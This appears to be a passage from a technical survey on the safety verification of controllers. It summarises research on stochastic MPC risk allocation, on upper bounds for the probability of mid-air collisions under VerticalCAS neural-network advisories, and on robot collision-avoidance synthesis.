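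*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (April 2026) presents a controller that chooses the risk shares again each time it replans. It also chooses a feedback law, a rule for correcting deviations from the plan. These choices affect each other because a better feedback law reduces the spread of future positions, and the required margin is that spread multiplied by a factor that depends on the risk share. Optimising both freely is generally intractable, so the controller picks one of 125 feedback laws computed in advance.

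In a simulated path-planning task with ten steps, the fastest version took 0.31 seconds on average to find a plan, compared with 1.40 seconds for trying every feedback law in turn. With an obstacle, the times were 0.35 and 224 seconds. The vehicle model uses time steps of 0.1, presumably seconds, so even the fastest version would be too slow to replan at every step. The paper does not measure how much the controller gains over equal shares.

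The total risk limit of 15% applies to one ten-step plan. The controller makes a new plan with a new risk allowance at every step, so the limit does not cover the whole journey.

### From single decisions to collisions

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single decision, so a network that satisfies all ten could still give a sequence of advice that ends in a collision. A violation may also be harmless, such as an unnecessary turn.

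*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) bounds the probability of the near mid-air collision itself, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. (A different Katz led the Reluplex work.) The paper studies VerticalCAS, a set of open-source networks loosely modelled on the vertical logic of the ACAS X family and distinct from the ACAS Xu networks. The VerticalCAS networks tell an aircraft to climb, descend or do neither.

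The analysis uses a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. If s is a state and π(s) is the network's advice in it, the probability of an eventual collision satisfies

P(s) = Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) × P(s′),

where T gives the probability of moving to each next state s′. Collision states have P = 1. The calculation works backwards from them and stops at the first collision on any path, so a path that stays in danger for many steps counts only once.

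The states are continuous, so Sydney Katz and colleagues divide them into cells and make the result an upper limit in two ways:

- A neural network verifier finds every piece of advice that the network could give somewhere in the cell. The calculation assumes the most dangerous one.
- Each possible movement of the aircraft leads from a cell to a region that may touch several others. The calculation assigns its whole probability to the most dangerous of them.

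Both steps can make the limit very loose. The program therefore splits a cell when the cells that one movement can reach have very different collision probabilities. The next table shows the effect of splitting in a simplified problem where the intruder descends at 90 feet per second and the two aircraft are 40 seconds from losing horizontal separation. The threshold is the largest difference the program accepts without splitting a cell.

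| Splitting during the calculation | Cells | Time | Upper limit on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Threshold 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Threshold 0.005, also splitting where the choice of advice matters | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

The calculation for the full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. If both aircraft are in level flight 40 seconds before losing horizontal separation, the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0473. Over all starting states at that time, it is below 0.0605. These upper limits were close to, but somewhat higher than, the results of 1,000 simulations from various starting points.

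These figures apply to encounters in which the aircraft are already on course to meet horizontally, and they take the worst relative altitude, so they are not collision rates for ordinary flights. The aircraft model is also pessimistic, because it delays the response to each piece of advice and makes the aircraft accelerate the wrong way 20% of the time.

This analysis gives a limit for every starting state, so it does not need an assumed input distribution, which was the main weakness of the ACAS Xu certificate calculated earlier. The guarantee depends instead on the model of how the aircraft move. If pilots respond more slowly than the model assumes, the true probability could exceed this limit.

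The number of cells multiplies as inputs are added, as does the number of boxes in branch and bound. VerticalCAS has only four inputs per network, and Sydney Katz and colleagues say the method will not scale well to controllers that take images as input.

A simpler approach is to describe the network only by how often it is wrong. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) does this for a neural network that predicts from sensor data whether a robot is about to collide. It models the system as a Markov chain, a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. Four probabilities describe how often the network predicts "collision" or "no collision" when the robot is about to collide and when it is not. The controller's settings must give the robot at least a 90% chance of finishing its task without a collision.

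The result can only be as reliable as those four probabilities, which don't show whether mistakes persist. Suppose a robot has five chances to notice an obstacle and misses it with probability 10% each time. If the misses are independent, it misses all five with probability 0.00001. If one miss means it will miss every time, the probability is 10%. Persistent mistakes make the union bound too cautious when one mistake is enough to cause an accident, but they make it dangerous to assume independence when the system relies on getting another chance.
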